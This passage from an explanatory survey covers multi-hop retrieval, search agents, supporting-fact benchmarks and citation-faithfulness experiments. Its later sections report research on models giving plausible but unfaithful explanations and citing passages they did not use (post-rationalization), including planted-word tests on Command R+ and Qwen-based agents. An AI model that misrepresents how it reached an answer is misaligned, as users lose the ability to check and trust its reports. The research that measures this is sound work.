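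The theorem gives only a minimum, and vectors need more numbers in practice. Weller and colleagues had a program adjust vectors directly until every pair of documents in a small collection had a query that retrieved it. Although these vectors didn't have to represent language, 100 documents needed more than 18 numbers per vector, compared with the theorem's minimum of 4. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimate that vectors of 768 numbers could make every pair retrievable among about 1.7 million documents, and vectors of 4,096 numbers among 250 million.

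The LIMIT test uses very simple text. It has 50,000 documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, which has $\binom{46}{2} = 1{,}035$ possible pairs, so the queries use nearly every pair.

Leading vector models struggled to find even 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. In a small version with only 46 documents, the best models found fewer than 60% of the right documents in their top two results. BM25 was almost perfect on the full test, because the queries repeat the documents' words. When the researchers replaced the words in the small version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by nearly 90%, and it did worse than most vector models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given all 46 documents at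 once.

These failures don't confirm the theorem, because something other than the length of the vectors must have caused them. Weller and colleagues showed that vectors of 12 numbers can represent every pair in the small version, and the models they tested had vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. Unfamiliar material doesn't explain the failures either, since training a model on similar examples only raised the share of relevant documents it found in its top ten results from almost nothing to 2.8%.

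LIMIT is therefore good evidence that current vector search can fail on easy questions, and the theorem explains why very large result sets will always be a problem. Neither explains the failure on the RNA question. LIMIT's queries include what is being searched for, and each correct document can be recognized without the others. The RNA question doesn't mention the nuclear membrane, and longer vectors wouldn't supply that missing information.

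### Search agents

A search agent is a language model that can search as often as it needs to. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, write the usual loop as

$$C_t = [I, x, y_0, O_0, \ldots, y_{t-1}, O_{t-1}], \qquad y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid C_t)$$

The model's input at turn $t$, $C_t$, consists of the instructions $I$, the question $x$, and all the model's earlier outputs $y$ with the search results $O$ that followed them. From this input, the model $\pi_\theta$ produces either another search or the final answer. Unlike the two-step method for QASC, the loop has no fixed number of hops, and the model writes each query itself.

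OpenAI's BrowseComp is a common test for such agents. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find, because each question describes its subject only through indirect clues. Two agents searching the live web may get different results for the same query, so *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. A model proposed evidence for each clue, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking it. The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 contain the final answer.

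Because the collection is fixed, one search can be compared with many searches by the same search engine. The table gives the share of evidence documents found with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a vector model. In the first two rows, the whole question is the query.

| Search | BM25 | Vector model |
|---|---|---|
| One search, top 5 results | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| One search, top 100 results | 4.7% | 47.7% |
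| GPT-5, 22 or 23 searches with 5 results each | 61.7% | 79.0% |

With BM25, GPT-5 got at most about 116 results per question, barely more than the 100 from the single search, but it found 13 times as much of the evidence. BM25 was the same in both cases, so nearly all of the improvement came from the queries. The gain with the vector model was smaller but still large.

Finding the evidence was also the main obstacle to answering. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered 35.4% of the questions correctly when it searched with the vector model, and 93.5% when Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence documents. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 55 percentage points on average, so users could not rely on that confidence to decide which answers to trust. For GPT-5, which answered 70.1% correctly, the gap was about 9 points.

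By November 2026, GPT-5.4 had answered 94.9% of this benchmark's questions correctly and found 94.5% of the evidence, using Vuong and colleagues' search software with the vector model AgentIR-4B. According to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026), AgentIR-4B encodes the agent's query and latest reasoning together as a vector. A linking term in that reasoning can therefore influence the search even if the query omits it.

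The software retrieves 300 long passages this way and scores them again by comparing individual words. The formula is Yadav and colleagues' alignment score without the rarity weights, but each word's vector now depends on the words around it. The agent gets a short extract from each of the ten best passages and can fetch the surrounding text. GPT-5.4 scored 91.5% and 84.7% with other search software and the same index.

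Vuong and colleagues also tested a smaller agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. It answered 4.6% of the questions from its parametric memory, 62.6% with plain vector search, and 80.1% with the full software. Answers to such questions depend almost entirely on retrieved text, at least for a model of that size.

A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. With the same software, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% on 232 questions about 6 million Wikipedia articles, and 68.4% on 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions with a collection of 553 million web documents. The questions differ between these tests, so the scores don't isolate the effect of collection size. Chen and colleagues measured that effect for single searches by enlarging their collection to 9.8 million documents. The share of evidence in the vector model's top 100 fell from 47.7% to 37.6%, although some of the added documents may have been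 unmarked evidence.

Agents can also do well on the live web if they are allowed enough searches. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5 with different limits on search turns. The model answered 35.8% of the questions correctly with one turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25. The runs didn't all include the same number of questions, but the differences in score are much too large for that to explain. In another run, the system searched once with the question before the model started work, much like a single-hop system. The score was 11.0%, though the model was also set to reason less, which may explain some of the drop. Each question cost about $0.99 with 25 turns and $0.14 with one.

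### How errors build up and how agents recover

Repeated searching creates more chances to fail. Suppose that each hop finds the fact it needs 90% of the time, and that the hops are independent. The chance of finding all the facts for a three-hop question is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

so the system lacks at least one fact for 27% of such questions. With six hops, the chance of finding everything is only 53%. Real hops aren't independent, and this can make things worse, because a wrong fact at the first hop usually leads to a wrong query at the second.

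Trying again helps a great deal. If an agent notices every failed search, and a second attempt also works 90% of the time, each hop succeeds with a probability of $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$. Three hops then succeed 97% of the time. If the agent notices only half of its failures, each hop succeeds with a probability of

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.945$$

and three hops succeed 84% of the time. The second attempt also has to be different from the first, since the same query would return the same results.

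In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) studied how agents search in practice by running six open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search engine and tools. After a search, an agent could add or drop a condition in its query, try a completely new angle, or open a document to read more. New angles made up 44% to 70% of the changes from one query to the next. Near-repeats were rare, but they were most common for the weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b (5.0%, compared with 1.5% or less for the others).

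Depending on the agent, between 77% and 94% of searches brought up no new evidence, and the agents found most of their evidence early. When an agent found a document containing the answer, it nearly always did so within 25 searches. Agents typically searched two to three times as long when they ended up with a wrong answer or none as when they were right, so a long search usually suggests that the agent is struggling. GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent at 74.1%, typically made 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b made 33 and got 38.0% right.

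This is consistent with the gains Claude Opus 5 made with more turns. A higher turn limit lets an agent continue when it needs to, whereas the number of searches it makes also reflects how hard the question is for it.

For five of the six agents, more than half of the failures occurred because the agent never found a document with the answer. In the rest, it found one and still failed. On 366 questions, some agents found such a document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Since the questions are the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap. Liu and Zhu point out, though, that a model that already has some knowledge of the answer may also write better queries.

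The 73.8% also means that about a quarter of the attempts failed even though the agent had found a document with the answer. Some of these failures were minor, as a rough text comparison suggests that up to a fifth of an agent's wrong answers differed from the right one mainly in format. In others, the agent reached its input limit before it could answer, or misread what it had found. Research agents also make errors when citing sources.

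An agent can recover from a failed search only if it detects the failure. One question in the benchmark asks for a state bird, and the clues include the height of the capitol, the state's population growth, the year of the governor's marriage and a border with a region of a neighboring country. Kimi K2.6 checked one state after another against the clues and arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird after 37 searches. GLM 5.1 interpreted the border clue as allowing states outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, found a way to make every other clue fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal after 38 searches.

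## Tests of models trained to output supporting facts

A system that has found the right sentences can list them with its answer, which gives readers something to check. Whether the list also shows how the system reached the answer depends on how the system produces the list, though readers can easily assume that it does.

### HotpotQA's supporting facts

The crowd workers who wrote the HotpotQA questions saw two Wikipedia paragraphs at a time. One worker got paragraphs about the rock bands Malfunkshun and Mother Love Bone, and asked for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the worker marked five of the eight sentences as supporting facts. In the easier version of the test, a system gets the two paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, paragraphs that a keyword search returned for the question.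 In the harder version, it has to search Wikipedia.

Yang and colleagues score the answer and the facts together. Precision $P$ is the share of the system's output that is right, and recall $R$ is the share of the correct output that the system produced. For each question,

$$P_{\text{joint}} = P_{\text{ans}}P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = R_{\text{ans}}R_{\text{sup}}, \qquad \text{joint } F_1 = \frac{2P_{\text{joint}}R_{\text{joint}}}{P_{\text{joint}}+R_{\text{joint}}}$$

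Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" and lists four sentences, three of which are among the five marked sentences. The answer has a precision and recall of 1, so the joint precision is 3/4, the joint recall is 3/5 and the joint F1 is 0.67. If the answer were completely wrong, the joint score would be 0 however good the facts were. A stricter measure, joint exact match, counts only questions where both the answer and the whole set of facts are right.

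In the easier version, Yang and colleagues' own system got the answer exactly right for 45.5% of the questions, the set of facts for 22.2%, and both for 12.0%. It therefore listed exactly the right facts for 26% of the questions it answered correctly and 19% of those it answered incorrectly, so having the right evidence was only weakly connected to having the right answer. The connection is probably somewhat stronger than these figures suggest, because people disagree about which sentences are necessary. When Yang and colleagues compared crowd workers with each other, both the answer and the facts matched exactly for only 52% of the questions.

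The system's design does not require its answer to come from the sentences it lists as supporting facts. The two outputs share the lower layers of one network, and training rewards each for matching the workers' labels.

### Answers from a single paragraph

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve protects. A system is meant to use the reserve to identify the bonobo, then find the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs provided describes an animal, so a system can go straight to that paragraph and ignore the reserve.

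To find out how often such shortcuts work, Min, Wallace and colleagues built a version of BERT that read each paragraph separately and could not combine information across paragraphs (*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, 2019). Its F1 for answers was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time. It still scored 52.1 when they cut each question to five tokens, starting from the question word.

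People could do the same. Graduate students scored 87.4 on 200 questions with all ten paragraphs, and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two necessary paragraphs. The researchers then read 100 questions of this type, in which a linking person or thing connects two paragraphs, to see why:

| What the question required | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors were easy to rule out | 35% |
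| One paragraph, because the question had more conditions than it needed | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question was simple | 8% |
| Unclear, because the labelled answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

For example, one question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures includes the detail that he was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so this detail isn't needed to identify him. Questions that compare two things were better tests of whether a model combines facts. When a comparison required both paragraphs, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance.

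In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence without seeing the others. It still picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. Surface cues explain some of this. For example, one question is about where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, and the sentence with the answer, Delhi, repeats "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office". Chen and Durrett acknowledge that containing the answer is a loose standard, because one sentence can contain several plausible answers. Their result for WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset, doesn't have this problem. A model that saw no passages chose the right option 59.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the best system they listed, which did read the passages.

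A system that found "pygmy chimpanzee" by looking for the only animal in the text could still list the sentence about the reserve, because it had learned from the labels to list such sentences. The list would be correct and support the answer, but it would misrepresent how the system reached that answer.

### MuSiQue

Better distractors were only a partial remedy. When Min and colleagues chose new ones that misled their single-paragraph model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained the model with distractors of the same kind, its score rose to 60.1.

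*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) instead built about 25,000 new questions by joining simple ones. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before joining such a pair, the researchers removed the name from the second question and gave a trained model "Who succeeded ___?" with ten paragraphs. If the model still found Pohamba, they discarded the pair. They also discarded first questions that a model could answer without any paragraph. Each finished question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors are paragraphs that answer other simple questions.

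Trivedi and colleagues explain the aim with a small calculation. Let $p$ be the chance that a model performs one step correctly, and $r$ the chance that it gets the last step right without the earlier ones. A model that takes all $k$ steps succeeds with probability at most $p^k$, while one that skips to the last step succeeds with probability $r$, regardless of $k$. With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.6$, taking all the steps is better for two-hop questions (0.64 versus 0.6) but much worse for four-hop questions (0.41 versus 0.6). A dataset encourages a model to take every step only if $r$ is smaller than $p^k$.

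They tested the result with models that lacked something the task was supposed to require, trained on about 20,000 questions from each dataset. The scores are F1:

| What the model had to do, and with what | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Answer from the question alone | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| Answer from the paragraphs, without the question | 18.4 | 3.4 |
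| Pick the supporting paragraphs, without the question | 67.6 | 0.0 |

In the bottom row, a model that never saw the question picked out HotpotQA's supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 67.6. A good score for supporting facts on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that a system connected the facts to the question.

MuSiQue didn't remove every shortcut, since a model using a single paragraph still scored 32. The best model, which split each question into steps and answered them in turn, scored 57.9 on two-hop, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop questions. A model that answered directly scored about 42 on all three. It may often have skipped to the last step, since the calculation predicts that such a model's score won't fall as steps are added. However, the questions also differ in other ways.

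Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *ConRAG* (2026). But the dataset's filter relied on models from around 2020, and its simple questions come from datasets based on Wikipedia. The leading models of late 2025 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so a current model may well be able to name Nujoma's successor without being given any text.

### Asking the component questions

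If a model answers a multi-hop question by taking the intended steps, it should also answer the questions that make up those steps, and its answers should agree. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022) tested this on two text-to-text models in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*. One was UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on many question-answering datasets, which they used closed-book. The other was the BART model from Lewis and colleagues' retrieval-augmented system. To remove the uncertainty of search, they gave BART two passages for each component question, one with the answer and one without it.

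They used ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset whose questions they could split in two by rule, and trained both models on whole and component questions. All figures are percentages:

| | Closed-book | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| First component question right | 32.9 | 58.7 |
| Second component question right | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| Multi-hop question right | 33.3 | 60.3 |
| Multi-hop question right when both components were right | 85 | 88 |
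| Multi-hop question right when only the second was right | 46 | 75 |
| Same final answer by both routes | 36.1 | 65.5 |

For the last row, the researchers inserted the model's own answer to the first component into the second, then compared its answer to the second with its answer to the whole question. The closed-book model's two answers matched only about a third of the time.

The model sometimes got a two-step question wrong even though it could answer each step correctly. It correctly answered that Corona Light comes from Mexico and that Felipe Calderón was president of Mexico in 2011. But when asked who was president in 2011 of the country where Corona Light is made, it answered Juan Manuel Santos, who was president of Colombia. In other cases, it answered the two-step question correctly despite getting the first step wrong. It gave the Indianapolis Colts as the winners of a 2006 championship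 that the Seattle Seahawks had won, but correctly named the Seahawks' stadium when asked where the champions played.

A model that fails the first step but answers the whole question correctly hasn't always taken a shortcut. Some first steps require a complete list, and a model can often answer the whole question without every item on it. The rules also produced clumsy wording, such as "Return the team won the 2006 NFC championship", which may have caused some mistakes. When a closed-book model lacks a fact, its guesses may also differ each time. None of these explains the Corona case, where the model had both facts but didn't combine them.

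Passages made the answers much more consistent, but BART still correctly answered three-quarters of the multi-hop questions for which it got the first component wrong and the second right. Evidently, it didn't always use the text for both steps, even when it was given both.

These models are far smaller than those of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The component questions are still useful. In an experiment in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model works through MuSiQue training questions component by component and is then tested on how well it answers new questions directly.

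### Plausible and faithful explanations

The score for supporting facts measures agreement with the sentences that people marked. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their example is a system with a separate component, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a justification for each decision. Its justifications will tend to be plausible, but nothing makes them faithful. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that a convincing explanation can also accompany a wrong answer.

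An explanation can also describe a model's decision faithfully without being a correct argument for the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that makes this distinction. If a system chose "pygmy chimpanzee" because only one paragraph was about an animal, that explanation would be faithful, but it wouldn't prove the answer. Citation faithfulness also requires support for the claim.

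HotpotQA's labels record which facts people considered necessary, so they can't settle which explanations are faithful. They also don't record the order in which a person would use the facts. *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* (2019) notes that no multi-hop dataset at the time marked the true chain of reasoning, so it reconstructs the chain from the position of the answer.

### Removing the evidence

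A more direct way to test whether a model used its evidence is to take the evidence away. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of seven datasets with evidence marked by people, defined two measures. Let $x$ be the full input, $r$ the evidence the model offers, and $m(\cdot)_j$ the probability that the model gives to its original answer $j$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

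$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the answer's probability when the evidence is removed, so a high score means the evidence influenced the answer. Sufficiency is the fall when only the evidence is kept. A low sufficiency score is better, because it means the evidence alone was enough for the model to reach its answer.

Suppose a model reads ten passages, answers that Roosevelt was born in 1882, and lists one sentence as evidence. The question stays in the input throughout.

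| Text in the input | Probability of "1882" |
|---|---|
| All the passages | 0.90 |
| All the passages without the listed sentence | 0.82 |
| Only the listed sentence | 0.88 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. The evidence is enough to support the answer, but the model hardly needs it. Another passage may also give the date, or the model may remember it. A fourth measurement, with no text, would help distinguish these explanations. If the probability of "1882" stayed near 0.80, the likely source would be parametric memory, and if it dropped to 0.10, the likely source would be the other passages.

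Comprehensiveness measures how much the answer depends on a sentence being present, so a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentence. If two passages give the same date, the model may have taken it from one but would have used the other if the first had been missing. Removing either one would then change little.

Results on MultiRC show how much the words that influence a model's output can differ from the words people choose as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of each input by importance in several ways, then removed the top-ranked words in steps from 1% to 50%. One ranking used attention, the weights a network uses to set how much each word contributes to its next calculation. Another used LIME, which repeatedly alters the input and measures how the output changes.

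| Ranking | Agreement with people's evidence (0 to 1) | Average fall in probability after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.029 |

Attention's word rankings agreed best with people's judgments, but removing the words it ranked highest had little more effect on the model than removing random words. Removing the words LIME ranked highest had a much larger effect. The comparison favors LIME somewhat, because LIME finds important words by altering the input, much as the test does.

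Removing text can also create an input unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a paragraph with half its words missing or a sentence starting with "he" after the sentence with the name is gone. The answer's probability may then fall because the input is strange, and the measure would wrongly count this as influence of the removed text. DeYoung and colleagues reuse the same model after each removal. They mention a related method, ROAR, that retrains a model on the shortened inputs so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But the retrained model can learn to rely on other words, so the result no longer describes the model that gave the answer. Comparing with random removals, as in the table, is an easy partial remedy. Removing whole sentences probably also does less damage than removing single words.

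In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) turned both measurements into a training method. They treated sentences as evidence if adding them raised the model's confidence and erasing them lowered it. They trained the model to be confident when the evidence was present and much less confident when it was missing. Their example of a shortcut is a question about which country became independent when World War II ended, with a passage containing only the fact that Korea became independent in 1945. A model that answers "Korea" may be naming the only country in the passage. Or it may have the date the war ended stored in its parameters, in which case its reasoning is sound but a reader can't see half of its evidence.

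### Writing the facts before the answer

*Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction* (Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) presents PathFiD, which ties the supporting facts and the answer more closely together. PathFiD extends Fusion-in-Decoder, the system in which T5 reads many passages at once. Each input sentence gets a numbered marker. T5 then generates one sequence containing the title of the first passage, the markers of its supporting sentences, the same for the second passage, and finally the answer. Because the facts come before the answer, they can influence it.

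On HotpotQA, PathFiD got 65.8% of the answers exactly right, compared with 64.4% for the same model trained to output only answers. It listed exactly the right supporting facts for 59.3% of the questions. A version that read passages in pairs got 72.7% of the answers and 64.9% of the sets of facts exactly right.

For 90.3% of the questions, PathFiD's answer appeared in the sentences it had listed. The reference answer appeared in them for 95.3%. So for at least 5% of the questions, the listed sentences contained the right answer, but PathFiD gave one that wasn't in any of them. A few of these may be rewordings, but the answer doesn't have to come from the list, because the model still has access to all ten passages and its parametric memory while writing it. Yavuz and colleagues consider the grounding strong evidence that the listed path matches the model's real process, but add that it is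 "still quite implicit". Even with that caveat, their claim seems too strong, because an answer can appear in a sentence that the model didn't use.

Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023), in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, found that PathFiD sometimes gave right answers with the wrong passages or facts. When they trained PathFiD themselves, writing the evidence first barely changed the share of right answers on HotpotQA (65.3%, compared with 65.6% without it), but raised it from 36.0% to 42.3% on MuSiQue. This fits the shortcut findings, since writing out the steps should help most when the question can't be answered without them. On MuSiQue, however, the model also wrote the intermediate answers, which may have helped more than the list of passages did.

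Ramesh and colleagues then added the links between passages, so that a name in one passage led to the passage about that person or thing. On MuSiQue, this raised the answer score to 46.0% and the score for sets of supporting passages from 62.1% to 65.1%. But the model could still answer from text it didn't list.

### Showing the answerer only the selected sentences

The other design splits the work between two models. A selector $S$ reads the question $q$ and all the documents $D$ and picks some sentences. An answerer $A$ sees only the question and those sentences:

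$$a = A\big(q,\; S(q, D)\big)$$

This guarantees that the answerer used no other retrieved text. Rewriting the rest of the documents would not change the answer as long as the selector still picked the same sentences. DeYoung and colleagues therefore regard such systems as inherently faithful and don't apply their two measures to them.

The guarantee covers everything the answerer received, which can be more than the system shows. In one model that Trivedi and colleagues tested on MuSiQue, the selector passed on three, five or seven paragraphs, and the answerer then marked the supporting ones. It could have used a paragraph that it didn't mark. Similarly, the answerer in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains* (2019) reads sentences from several candidate chains of evidence at once. The guarantee helps a reader only if the system shows everything it gave the answerer.

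Nor does the design keep out parametric memory. The answerer may write "1882" from memory whether or not the selected sentence gives the date.

The selection may also be unsound. DeYoung and colleagues note that their argument assumes the two parts are independent. If the parts are trained together, the selector could work out the answer from the full text and pick sentences that signal it, whether or not those sentences are evidence. Training the parts separately prevents this but doesn't ensure sensible choices. One of their separately trained systems classified film reviews as positive or negative with an F1 of 0.86, but the words it selected overlapped with those people had marked with an F1 of only 0.145. Reviews contain many clues, so some of the sentences it selected may have been good evidence that nobody had marked.

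HUG, from Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *HOP, UNION, GENERATE*, learns to select evidence using only right answers, without marked facts. It first picks a set of documents and then sentences from each one. For a question about the two rivers that meet at the town where Copsi, an earl of Northumbria, went to live, it picked the articles on Copsi and York. A simpler variant, with the same guarantee about what the answerer saw, scored each document separately and picked an article about the publisher Two Rivers Press instead of the one on York. On questions with a linking person or thing, the variant's F1 for answers was only about 4 points lower than HUG's (71.6, compared with 75.7), but its F1 for supporting sentences was about 16 points lower (55.2, compared with 71.0). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the variant often reached its answers by the wrong reasoning.

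Such training works only if the answerer needs the evidence. Models can answer some MultiRC questions by common sense. One asks what a judge told a Mr. Thorndike about the law, and "the law is not vindictive" is a good guess without the story. When Zhao and colleagues replaced BART as the answerer with RoBERTa, which only had to classify each option as right or wrong, the F1 for supporting sentences on MultiRC fell from 48.4 to 20.0. The same change made almost no difference on a fact-checking dataset, where the model can't judge a claim without the evidence.

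More recent systems add a check at the end. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes one that splits a MuSiQue question into steps, extracts evidence for each step and has a language model approve it. A language model then checks that the final answer is consistent with the approved chain before the system accepts it. This tests whether the evidence supports the answer, and would catch a list of facts that supported a different one. An answer that came from memory would still pass if the chain agreed with it.

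## Experiments on whether language models use the passages they cite

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions that a citation of a passage for a statement must meet to be faithful:

- The system retrieved the passage.
- The passage supports the statement.
- The passage causally affected the statement.

Most evaluations of citations, including audits of commercial products, check only the second condition.

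Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. The first retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and the second that Berlin has the best nightlife. The system answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have read the answer there, or it may have recalled Berlin from training and then looked for a document that agreed, which is post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so a user cannot tell from it which one happened. Post-rationalization becomes visible only when it produces a wrong citation, for example when the system cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

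A system that writes its answer first and then searches for pages to cite can't produce faithful citations, because the pages didn't affect the answer. Faithful citations are possible when a system reads the passages first and cites them as it writes, but it may still answer from memory. In that case, Wallat and colleagues think it should cite its own memory or leave the citation out.

Nobody can observe the third condition directly, so they propose two signs of it. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, a model that relied on the passage should give a different answer or reach the same answer another way. If someone adds irrelevant text, the citations should not change unless the answer does. Their experiment tests the second sign.

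### Planting words in other passages

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved text with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took a cited statement from each answer, usually a fragment of two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage that the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. A bare fragment doesn't support anything, so if the model cited the altered passage, they took this as a sign of post-rationalization.

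Changing the input can change the whole answer, so the percentages below cover only the 63–70% of new answers that still contained the original statement.

| Passage that received the planted words | How often Command R+ cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage cited for another statement | 55% |
| A passage judged relevant but not cited | 57% |

The last figure is for one model, Command R+, in the worst of three conditions, with text that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. Yet the paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats this as a fact about current systems in general.

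The 57% figure may be too high even as a measure of how easily the model is misled. If Command R+ never cited the doctored passage when it failed to repeat the statement, it cited that passage in only about 36–40% of all re-runs. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one statement, so it may sometimes have kept the original citation and added the doctored passage as a second.

### A reproduction with a control

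In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a stricter design and a much smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*). They told the model to use only the five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so a new citation had to replace the old one. For each cited sentence, a program took the four consecutive words with the most letters, added them to the end of a passage the answer hadn't cited, and ran the model again. It then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked whether that sentence cited the altered passage.

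One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the Wikipedia article on Ledger, which says so. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article on Ledger was still among its passages.

Their main improvement is a control. A model might cite the doctored passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they ran it on the same passages without those words and subtracted:

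$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{control})$$

The control rate has to be zero when the passage is one of the original five and the original answer didn't cite it. Removing the four words restores the original input, and because the model always picks the most likely token, it repeats its original answer.

The control matters more for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The researchers picked these passages because they were cited, so without planting, 100% had a citation somewhere in the answer. After planting, 79–90% still had one, but given that baseline, the high rate is not by itself evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

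These are the attributable rates for uncited passages, in percent. The first results column is for the original model, and the other three are for search agents that other groups trained from it.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
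| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text and produces longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences explains RAGTruth's low rate. Either way, a rate from one dataset shouldn't be quoted as a fixed property of a model.

The three agents were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good outputs, here mainly final answers that match a reference. This training didn't make their citations less likely to follow the planted words. The only statistically clear difference from the original model was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate of following them was 3 points higher. The result isn't surprising, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward for its answer. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a training penalty for citations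 that follow planted words.

The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect of training. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for themselves. They may cite differently when they choose their own evidence.

### What a moved citation shows

In the Ledger case, four words that don't form a sentence moved the citation away from an article that supports the answer, so the citation was evidently only weakly tied to the meaning of the text. This is a defect for readers, though its severity varies. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single article, so a moved citation would still have led to the right article.

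The test doesn't show where the answer came from. In the first run, the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article or from its training. In the second, it could also have taken the name from the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan write that the model cited a source it did not use, but a moved citation can't establish that.

They acknowledge another interpretation. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and after planting, the cartoon passage did contain the words of the answer, so citing it could count as following the instruction. They haven't checked a sample of cases by hand, which would help to settle how often each interpretation applies.

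The test can also miss post-rationalization. A model could answer every question from memory, then read the five passages carefully and cite the one that best supports its answer. Planted fragments would never mislead it, so it would score 0% even though none of its citations would be faithful. The true share of unfaithful citations on Natural Questions could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

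### False passages against correct memories

Testing for the other sign that Wallat and colleagues proposed requires changing the evidence. In October 2026, Zhou, Chen and colleagues did this with 15 systems in *RAG-Stress*. They first asked each system every question without documents and kept the questions it answered correctly. Then they edited one assertion in a supporting passage so that it gave a particular wrong answer of the same type, such as another city, and measured how often the system switched from its correct answer to the planted one.

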